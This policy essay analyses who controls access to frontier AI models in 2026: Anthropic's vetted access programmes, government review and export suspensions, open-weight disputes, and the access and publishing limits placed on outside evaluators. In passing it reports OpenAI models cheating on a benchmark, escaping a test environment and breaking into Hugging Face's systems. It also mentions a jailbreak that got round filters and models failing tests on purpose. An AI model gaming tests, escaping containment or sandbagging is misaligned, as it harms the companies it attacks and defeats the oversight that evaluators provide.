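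Claude Security had Mythos more than six weeks before outside firms could apply through the programme to use the model even on their own systems. In October, they still could not apply to build products on it. Anthropic had a safety reason for using Mythos in its own product first, since it knew how that product worked and would have to inspect anyone else's. Even so, Anthropic was deciding when its competitors could offer what it already sold. This is better evidence for Singh's concern than anything that had happened when she wrote.

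Glasswing arguably also widened access. Most companies rely on software written by open-source maintainers, who rarely have money for advanced security tools. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* argued that the project would give these maintainers access. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations in April and promised another $35 million in credits in August. This partly answers the charge that Glasswing served only big companies, but it does not help a small security firm that competes with CrowdStrike.

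### Whether Anthropic was short of computing capacity

Some sceptics thought Anthropic limited access to Mythos because it could not serve more customers. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reported this in May, along with Anthropic's reply that its motive was purely safety. According to AI Directory's summary of a Financial Times article, the security expert Bruce Schneier also said that Anthropic was struggling to meet demand and might lack the computing power to share Mythos more widely.

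The suspicion was reasonable. Anthropic had cited a capacity shortage as one reason for cutting off Windsurf the year before. It also set the price of Mythos Preview, after the free credits ran out, at $25 per million tokens sent and $125 per million received, two and a half times what it charged for Fable 5 in June. Such a high price would fit with scarce capacity, although the model might also have been expensive to run.

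But a shortage of computing power would not explain why Anthropic required members to meet security standards, since a customer's security does not affect how much computing power it uses. A shortage explains even less after 9 June, when Anthropic began selling Fable 5 to the public. An Anthropic spokesperson told Semafor that Fable 5 differed from Mythos only in what the safeguards allowed, so a customer refused Mythos 5 could buy Fable 5 and use about as much computing power.

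Limited capacity may therefore have helped keep the group small for the first two months, but it cannot be the main reason Anthropic has kept vetting users since then. If capacity did play a part in April, Anthropic had an ordinary business reason for turning customers away, and its statement that the motive was purely safety was wrong.

### The comparison with certified pharmacies

Vetted access resembles the pharmacy certification that the FDA can require for dangerous drugs under ETASU. In both cases, a hazardous product goes only to those who have shown they can handle it. But the FDA approves the conditions a pharmacy must meet, while Anthropic writes its own conditions and could change them in October without anyone's approval. The US government helps review applicants only for the highest tier.

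The rivals hurt by restricted drug distribution were generic makers rather than the pharmacies excluded from it. Access to Mythos differs because the companies that want it often compete with one another, and some compete with Anthropic's own security product, so denying a firm access can directly help its competitors.

Anthropic also generally keeps records of what approved users do with its models, looks for misuse, and can cut off anyone it catches. It can therefore take more chances on little-known applicants than a drug company could, although it cannot take back an exploit that a model has already written.

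### Applying the first three questions

Security firms probably depend on a model of roughly this strength. Shares in CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and five other security companies fell by 5 to 11 percent in March after Fortune revealed that Mythos existed, because investors feared that AI would reduce demand for existing security products, according to Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*. In *Project Glasswing*, the research company Forrester called Anthropic a core dependency for many security vendors, at least until the next capable model came out.

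GPT-5.5 took only a few weeks to match Mythos Preview in the institute's tests, and a firm outside Glasswing could then apply to OpenAI instead. By August the security company Escape had joined both OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes. A firm now needs approval from at least one of the two companies to use a model this strong.

Each company controls its own model, and neither has to accept the other's approvals. A firm that both reject would be limited to the public versions or open-weight models.

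Safety is a strong reason to keep an unrestricted Mythos away from the public, but a weaker reason to keep the group with access so small. In June, Anthropic itself estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced security tools. About 200 had Mythos at the time.

Narrower restrictions also turned out to be possible. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that, as far as it knew, no AI developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. A week later it released Fable 5. The release was consistent with that statement, because Anthropic had not learned to separate defenders from attackers and instead made Fable 5 safe enough by blocking a wide range of security work, including legitimate work. Most of the public could therefore have the model's other abilities long before Anthropic solved that problem.

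In August Anthropic found a way to share some of the security abilities too. A product can run Mythos in the background and give the customer only a list of flaws and suggested repairs, so the customer cannot ask for an exploit. Anthropic needed time to test this design, and a list of flaws can still help an attacker who scans someone else's code. Even so, offering the design to small security firms at the same time as to Anthropic's partners would have reduced the partners' head start.

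### Signs of a sound gate

A few features make it easier to tell whether a company is vetting for safety or choosing its favourites:

- Published criteria let applicants know what they must prove. If there are none, companies have to lobby, and the best-connected tend to win.
- Deadlines prevent a company from refusing by delay, as Mylan accused Celgene of doing.
- Individual reasons for refusal let an applicant fix the problem, and an appeal to someone independent lets it challenge a bad decision.
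- An end date, or a condition that would end the restriction, makes the company justify keeping it.
- Equal timing means that the company's own products and its partners do not get the model long before competitors who meet the same standards.

| | Glasswing, April to October | Anthropic's tiers, December | OpenAI's programmes | GPT-5.6 preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Broad | Detailed | General factors | None |
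| Deadlines | None | Targets for two of three tiers | None stated | None |
| Reasons for refusal | None promised | General reasons published in October | None promised | None |
| Independent appeal | None | None | None stated | None |
| End date | None | None | None | "Coming weeks" |

Anthropic's current programme is a large improvement on Glasswing because applicants can see what evidence they need and roughly how long a decision should take. In October Anthropic also listed reasons it might reject an organisation, such as mainly serving military customers or working in a country whose government could force it to hand over access. But it did not promise to tell rejected applicants which reason applied. They can reapply after a week, which lets a firm supply a missing document but is of little help if Anthropic has misjudged it.

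The GPT-5.6 preview had the worst procedure and probably did the least harm. The government's criteria were unclear, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, and a company left out had nobody to complain to. But a two-week restriction can do only limited damage to a competitor, so an end date is useful even when the rest of the process is poor.

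Anthropic could fix the lack of an appeal by having an independent body review refusals. Its April announcement suggested that such a body might eventually take over this kind of work. The body would only need to examine the applicant, so it could review refusals without seeing how the model was built.

Setting an end date is harder, because each new model may be more dangerous than the last. A separate date for each level of ability would work better than one for the whole programme. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, some perhaps without safeguards. When that happens, withholding that level of ability from honest security firms will no longer do much to stop attackers.

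## Judging licensing, pre-release review and limits on open weights

A security firm that Anthropic rejects can still apply to OpenAI, but a government rule can cover every developer, so a start-up that cannot meet it has no alternative. However, only a government can restrain a careless developer against its will.

### Three ways to regulate a release

Governments can regulate the release of a model in three main ways, and many proposals mix them:

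- Licensing forbids release until a regulator gives permission.
- Pre-release review gives officials time to examine a model, but the developer may go ahead when the time runs out.
- Disclosure rules let developers release without permission, but make them publish safety plans, report incidents or hire outside evaluators, with penalties for those that don't.

None of the main American measures of 2026 formally requires a licence to release a model, as Altman's 2023 proposal would have done. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary review instead. The National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to these models before releasing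 them to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

The executive order's 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (Hayes, Jolson and colleagues) describes the 30 days as a review before public release. A rejected draft from May had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

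### Eighteen days without Fable

Ten days after the order, on 12 June, the government used a much stronger power: an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

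The directive gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around the model's filters. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique was used to find a few minor, known software flaws, and said that other public models could find them too. It argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so a rule that recalled models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases. This is only Anthropic's account, but the government published no evidence against it.

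The Commerce Department withdrew the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return the next day, DW reported. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, noted that the model returned with filters that sent users to weaker models more often.

The suspension hurt an incumbent, so official discretion does not always favour the largest companies. But Anthropic could keep selling its older models, while a start-up with only one model would have had nothing to sell for 18 days. According to Cato, another private company or organisation, which it did not name, had raised the claims about the jailbreak. If outsiders' complaints could lead to a suspension without published evidence, competitors would have a reason to complain.

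### The bills and the European law

The leading AI safety bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, relies mainly on disclosure. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a June draft under which large developers would have to hire verifiers, licensed through a federal agency, to check them twice a year. Models would not need a licence. Breaches of the safety requirements could cost up to $1 million a day.

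Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed an imminent risk. The risk would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would register with Commerce, could take payment from the laboratories they checked, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

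Safety advocates objected that the evaluators would not need a licence or have to meet any standard. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports a prediction by Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI that evaluators would compete to offer the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. The court would also have to weigh how much blocking a model would harm its developer, but would not be told to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Both federal bills would override state laws aimed at frontier AI.

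Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, promised to revise the draft bill's wording on state laws and said the draft did not include everything Anthropic would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that even as an opening offer it was a very bad sign. Mowshowitz and Hashim both saw a company protecting itself from the government. That motive is easy to understand after June, and it would explain the court procedure better than a wish to hold back rivals, since the procedure would protect rivals too.

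In Massachusetts, the leading laboratories backed different versions of an AI safety bill. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that Anthropic's preferred version required independent tests every six months, public reports on the results, and civil penalties. OpenAI endorsed a version without these requirements. By September the proposal required tests every four months, and OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. The state Senate has passed a testing requirement as part of an economic development bill, but the House version has no AI provisions. The two chambers have until 5 January to agree, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026).

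The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which sets duties for the makers of general-purpose models. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August. The Next Web reported in August that the Commission can inspect models, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to take a model off the market can have much the same effect as a licensing requirement, although the Act does not require a licence before release.

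| Measure | Main design | Models or companies covered | Status in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Voluntary review | Models the NSA finds highly capable at hacking | In force |
| June export controls | Suspension after release | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Ended 30 June |
| FRONTIER Act | Disclosure and licensed verifiers | Large frontier developers | Before Congress |
| Anthropic's draft | Disclosure and registered evaluators, with a court able to block | Frontier models | Under revision |
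| Massachusetts Senate text | Independent testing | The most capable models | In negotiation |
| EU AI Act | Disclosure and safety duties, with power to restrict sales | General-purpose models, with more duties for the most powerful | In force |

### What a $10 million rule costs

The simplest way a rule can entrench incumbents is by costing every company about the same. Suppose a safety law costs each developer $10 million a year: $4 million for two outside evaluations and $6 million for staff who write safety plans and deal with regulators. A laboratory with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 percent of it on compliance, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend half.

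Testing every four months instead of every six would add a third evaluation each year. It would cost $2 million, which is 0.01 percent of the large laboratory's revenue and 10 percent of the start-up's.

An exemption for smaller companies can remove most of this difference. Illinois now requires outside audits of frontier developers that earn more than $500 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. With that threshold, the start-up in the example would pay nothing. A company that had just passed $500 million would pay about 2 percent of its revenue, which is unlikely to keep it out of the market.

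Revenue is a poor measure of danger, however. A new laboratory with billions of dollars in investment but no sales could train a very dangerous model and remain exempt. Many laws therefore count the computing operations used to train a model. The June federal draft combined a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a revenue test, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, attacked Anthropic's draft for setting the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, warning that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A rough calculation supports his concern. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million,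 which a well-funded start-up could pay. A run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million. Both figures will fall as chips improve, so a fixed threshold will gradually cover smaller companies unless somebody updates it.

Scaling the cost to a company's size would help too. If the law in the example charged every developer 0.05 percent of revenue, the large laboratory would still pay $10 million and the start-up would pay $10,000. The start-up's evaluation would cost far more than that, so the government or the larger companies would have to cover the rest. The maximum fine under the EU AI Act, by contrast, is a larger share of turnover for small companies. A company with €20 million in turnover could in theory be fined €15 million, or 75 percent of turnover, while the largest companies risk 3 percent. The Commission is unlikely to impose the maximum on a small company, but investors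 may still worry about it.

### Delay, discretion and impossible duties

A delay is also harder on a small company. Suppose a start-up spends $3 million a month and has no product until it releases its first model. A 30-day review would cost it $3 million, and the 90 days in the May draft would have cost $9 million. An established laboratory can sell its previous model while it waits. This problem is mostly hypothetical for now, because few start-ups make models that the NSA would want to review.

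Companies that build on other developers' models may feel the effects sooner. Hayes and colleagues warn that the review could delay these companies' access to new abilities. Any competitors among the trusted partners will have the model first, as the members of Project Glasswing did.

Discretion favours companies that know what officials want. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that the White House described its review framework to a handful of technology companies but did not publish the details. More than two dozen AI safety advocates asked the government to release them, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for disclosure. The government could publish the deadlines, the reasons for a delay and the way to appeal, though the exact hacking test may need to stay secret so that developers cannot train their models to pass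 it.

Some duties are impossible for a developer to meet once it has published its weights. A law that required every developer to monitor use, correct faults in every copy and withdraw unsafe models would effectively ban open-weight models, even though it applied equally to everyone. Open-weight developers can still meet duties that end before release, such as publishing a safety plan or paying for a test. The EU AI Act exempts many open-source models from some documentation duties, but not those it classes as posing systemic risk. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk.

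### Evidence from European privacy law

The best evidence that regulation can increase concentration comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside suppliers of advertising, analytics and other technology more than 27,000 popular websites used before and after the law took effect. A week afterwards, the websites used 15 percent fewer suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, so market concentration rose by 17 percent.

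The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, although it lasted longer among advertising suppliers. The study supports the claim that a safety or privacy law can favour large suppliers, but also shows that the effect may not last. A law could easily favour large AI developers in the same way, because a hospital that fears liability may choose a famous developer over an unknown one with an equally safe model.

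*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the law led about a third of apps to leave and that half as many new apps arrived. Neither study measured whether the gain in privacy outweighed the harm. GDPR also applies to companies of every size, so an AI law with a high threshold should harm small developers less.

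### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, Lyons (2026) argued that Anthropic and OpenAI could absorb the cost of government approval far more easily than start-ups could. He did not doubt the sincerity of OpenAI's Sam Altman in asking for licensing, but wrote that the request had surprised economists less than most people. Lyons also doubted that approval would achieve much. Unlike a drug, which has fixed chemical properties, a model can respond to a nearly infinite range of requests, so a government test might give only a false sense of security.

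The Cato Institute called the voluntary review "a licensing system in disguise" because developers that refuse to take part will probably fear retaliation. It considered the review worse than the FDA's process in some respects, since the FDA must give technical reasons and follow a known procedure. Cato wants Congress to set narrow limits on what the government may restrict. Sacks thought some of the ideas in Anthropic's draft could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. Only Lyons would leave regulators little role, relying instead on companies to police themselves and on lawsuits when they cause harm.

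The main reply is that the largest companies would bear most of the duties. Illinois exempts companies below $500 million, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has backed proposals that exempt start-ups and universities whose models are less capable. OpenAI and Google opposed the Massachusetts testing rule, which they would hardly have done if they expected it to protect them from competition. Anthropic might still have a competitive reason to support a rule, because it already does similar tests and would have less to change than its rivals. But a rule that costs OpenAI more than Anthropic mainly affects competition among incumbents and does little to shut out newcomers.

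Self-policing has also failed since Lyons wrote in May. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI models trying to cheat on a benchmark escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Anthropic held back Mythos, which Lyons cites as responsible behaviour, but other companies that build such a model need not do the same. The threat of a lawsuit also deters a company less than it should when the company could cause more damage than it can pay for, as when a company worth $5 billion causes $50 billion of damage.

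Lyons is right that no test can prove a model safe. But tests can find particular dangers, as when GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated network in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. That is enough to justify testing the most capable models, but not certifying them as safe.

Critics of regulatory capture usually expect rules that are too strict for newcomers. Anthropic's draft could instead be too lenient, with audits that cost start-ups little but also do little to protect the public. If the threshold is as low as Sacks fears, the draft could impose paperwork on small companies and also make it hard to stop a dangerous model from a large company.

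### The July dispute over open weights

The capture argument became most heated over open-weight models. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 performed nearly as well as the best American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Reports followed that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

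On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* lists the 25 original signatories, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. Google and OpenAI joined within days, and by 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories. Anthropic did not sign, but eight of its 11 named outside partners in Project Glasswing did, including Amazon, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks.

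The letter's main argument is that open weights let companies and universities build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices. Customers can also keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. The signatories admitted that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They also defended ordinary distillation.

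Hugging Face's experience supports the point about defenders. When it tried to analyse the records of the July attack, commercial closed models refused to help for security reasons, so it ran open models on its own computers. The attack is much weaker evidence on whether open weights are dangerous, since the attacking models belonged to a company that mostly sells closed ones.

Commercial interests explain much of who did and did not sign the letter. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run models, while Anthropic earns its money from models that only it can supply. Those interests are not the full explanation, because Google and OpenAI signed even though they mostly sell closed models. Signing required little of them, however, because the signatories asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and did not commit to publishing anything.

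Anthropic replied on 27 July in a statement by Amodei. He denied that the company had ever sought a ban on open weights. He accepted that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, but said such a restriction would not stop criminals or foreign armies from using them. He proposed mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He doubted the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, particularly in biology, where making a vaccine can take years longer than making a weapon.

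Amodei's proposal could exclude open models even though it sounds neutral. Anthropic can sell Fable 5 to the public only because of its filters. If a laboratory published the weights of an equally capable model, users could remove any filters, so a regulator would have to judge the model as if it had none. The closed model could therefore pass the test while the open one failed. That result would be justified if the danger was real, and it would also leave the closed developer with one fewer competitor. Amodei pointed to new training methods that might make open models safer, which could eventually narrow the difference.

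In September, nearly 200 American start-ups asked the Trump administration for targeted safeguards instead of a ban on Chinese open models, according to The Standard's *Nearly 200 US startups urge Trump administration not to ban Chinese open*.

### When the state holds the gate

Dependence is greatest under a licensing law, because a developer cannot sell a model without permission and no rival product can replace a licence. A voluntary review creates less dependence, unless developers have good reason to fear what will happen if they decline, as some probably do after the June suspension.

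A ban on Chinese open weights would mostly affect companies that build products on them. A letter from Senator Cotton's office cites an estimate that nearly 80 percent of US start-ups build applications on Chinese models. The figure is second-hand, and a start-up that uses a model for one task may be able to replace it easily. But if even half that share rely on these models, a ban would raise costs for many small companies that compete with larger ones. It would also hurt researchers, who can study and modify open models far more freely than closed ones.

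The government has control in all these cases, so the most obvious conflict of interest from the drug disputes is absent. Celgene was refusing a competitor, whereas the Commerce Department does not compete with Anthropic. Incumbents can still influence the decision by helping to draft the law, seeing the review framework before others, paying the evaluators, or helping to choose which partners get early access. A fair system would let smaller companies see the same rules and keep developers from choosing partners on commercial grounds.

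There is a strong safety case for testing the most capable models before release, because they can now be used to attack a company's network. Safety is a weak reason to ban American businesses from using a Chinese model that anyone else can download, because attackers could still download it. Worries about hidden faults or foreign influence could justify keeping such models out of military systems or power grids, which is a much narrower restriction than a ban on all business use.

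The government may have had a good reason for the June suspension that it did not share. Without published evidence, outsiders could not tell whether a narrower step, such as blocking the particular technique, would have been enough. A statute could allow emergency suspensions that lapse after two weeks unless officials persuade a court to extend them. That would leave officials time to act on a real danger, and would have given Anthropic a hearing before the end of June.

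## Judging limits on outside evaluators and researchers

A court deciding whether to extend a suspension would need evidence about the model, including some from people who don't work for the developer. These outside evaluators and researchers want access to a model so they can test it, which is also why Mylan wanted thalidomide. Limits on their access are therefore the closest match in AI to a withheld drug sample.

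Unlike a generic drug maker, an evaluator usually has no competing product to sell, but it may publish findings the developer would rather keep private.

### What each level of access reveals

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes testers' access by how much of the model they can see, how much the company tells them and how long they have. For most purposes, access ranges from an ordinary account to a full view of the weights.

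| Access | What a tester can find | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | How the public version behaves, after release | Very little |
| Raised usage limits | Rare failures, and more reliable scores | Mostly the cost of computing |
| Model without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past its filters | Misuse by the tester |
| Internal documents | Whether the company's own tests support its claims | Leaks of confidential methods |
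| Weights and internal calculations | Hidden behaviour that questions alone can miss | Theft or reconstruction of the model |

Usage limits can keep testers from finding rare failures. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice once in every 1,000 answers. A tester who can ask only 500 questions has a 61 percent chance of missing it, but with 5,000 questions the chance falls below 1 percent.

Safeguards can also hide a model's abilities. If the model refuses to explain how to attack a network, the tester learns that the safeguard worked but not whether the model knew the answer. Developers can solve this by switching off the filters and supplying a version they never trained to refuse. Some also show testers the model's full reasoning, which may reveal that it failed a test on purpose.

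Internal documents help testers check whether a company has reported only its best results. With the deepest access, testers can examine the calculations inside the model or retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. They don't need their own copy of the weights, because they can work at the company's offices or through an API that exposes the model's internals.

### The EU's 20 working days

Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code asks signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. According to Charnock and colleagues, it treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The Code is much vaguer about access, which may follow "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues interpret these phrases as three levels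 of access, from asking the model questions to examining its internals, but a company could argue that fairly shallow access is enough.

Outside evaluators have often had less than 20 days to test a model before its release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists three weeks for one evaluator's work on GPT-5 in 2025 and eight days for another's work on GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Two testers had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. These evaluators were doing different jobs, so the figures don't prove that testing periods are shrinking. Charnock and colleagues found that in three weeks or less, testers can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. A longer testing period may delay the release, and the developer may change the model before testing ends.

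### What the ordinary terms forbid

Most researchers have only an ordinary account, so the terms of service decide what they may test. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. Anthropic's were the most detailed, followed by OpenAI's, while Google spread its rules over several documents, so users could not easily tell which ones applied. The comparison found problems for several kinds of academic research:

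- Security researchers who test whether they can get around a model's safeguards would break the terms, even if they did so to expose a weakness.
- OpenAI requires its approval for national security uses, but Davidson and colleagues found no direct link for requesting it.
- Social scientists may fall foul of Anthropic's limits on inferring people's emotions, or OpenAI's on classifying people by their behaviour or personal traits.
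- Psychologists often deceive participants in experiments, but Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek restrict passing off a chatbot as a human.

Most of these rules have an obvious protective purpose unrelated to competitors. Davidson and colleagues read the terms but did not interview researchers, so they could not show how many projects the rules had stopped. They propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research under ethical oversight.

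They also warn that AI companies may find it hard to benchmark OpenAI's or Anthropic's models without breaking the terms. Model providers evidently tolerate some benchmarking by rivals, since Anthropic promised to keep access open for that purpose when it cut off OpenAI. But a rival that relies on such a promise is in a weaker position than one with a contractual right to run and publish comparisons.

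Free credits don't remove these limits. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) lists an Anthropic programme that typically gave safety researchers $1,000 in API credits. At Fable 5.2's price, that would buy about 12,500 answers of 2,000 tokens each, enough for a modest study. But Anthropic's standard usage policies still applied, so the researcher could not try to defeat the safeguards. Some AI researchers may also trigger Anthropic's filter on frontier development. Open-weight models don't have these limits, but testing one doesn't show whether Claude's safeguards work.

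### The safe-harbour proposals

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks companies to promise a legal and a technical safe harbour to researchers who test models in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. The legal one would protect researchers from lawsuits, and the technical one would protect their accounts from suspension. OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, but many researchers still hesitated to test its safeguards.

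Several companies already protected people who reported ordinary security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account, but few extended this protection to research on a model's behaviour. Cohere and OpenAI were partial exceptions, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, and OpenAI had broadened its protection after seeing a draft of the paper's proposal. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

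*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 follow-up by Longpre and a different group of colleagues, proposed standard reports for flaws in AI systems, company programmes to receive them, and a way to pass each report to every developer it might affect. Sharing reports this way is useful because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's.

The terms that Davidson and colleagues collected later that year suggest that companies had not adopted a general safe harbour, although their conclusion may be too broad for OpenAI, given its earlier change. Companies have some reason for caution, since an attacker can claim to be a researcher, but they could limit the protection to people who register beforehand and report flaws privately first. Companies have gone much further for evaluators they invite.

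### Evaluators by invitation

All five major American developers had agreed by May 2026 to let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The arrangement is voluntary, and a developer can leave out a government tester, as Anthropic reportedly did with the UK's AI Security Institute for Mythos 5.1.

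Private evaluators have recently gained deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions.

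Sam Altman promised similar access at OpenAI in September. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four organisations that would work inside the company. Their access is narrower than he had suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its six-week pilot is not comparable to employee-like access. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether they can see anything beyond the agreed material, but Transluce may tell the public which requests OpenAI refused.

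Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. This arrangement is reasonable for a first trial, but it falls short of what Altman promised.

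Payment varies among outside evaluators. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. Transluce is taking no money for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Goodfire's position is less clear. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work.

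Developers choose the evaluators in all these private arrangements, so even a well-chosen evaluator knows it might not be invited back after a harsh report. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for each company to host several organisations that have no significant commercial ties to it and full control over what they write. Hosting several would also help with disputes over evaluators' leanings. According to Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026), critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long supported AI safety work.

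### What evaluators may publish

In 2025, OpenAI's contracts with outside evaluators gave it considerable power over what they published. According to the excerpts it released, evaluators had to get written approval before publishing and had to treat the output of unreleased models as confidential. The contract terms were also confidential, so an evaluator might not have been free to explain how the contract had limited its work.

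The newer agreements are better in this respect. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits on its work as an essential part of its four-month pilot with OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove information because it is confidential, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence before publishing anything it learns from a conversation with an employee, but it may tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

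Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because some of the greatest dangers may arise before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the July attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo was seeking this kind of work at the time, but the point about timing is sound. OpenAI will give Transluce's full findings to a safety committee of its foundation's board. The committee can press the company to act, but it is not an outside regulator.

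METR had more freedom at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company let METR share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This fits its fear of faster AI development, but a company protecting its trade secrets would remove the same passages. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made the cuts and whether they affected its findings.

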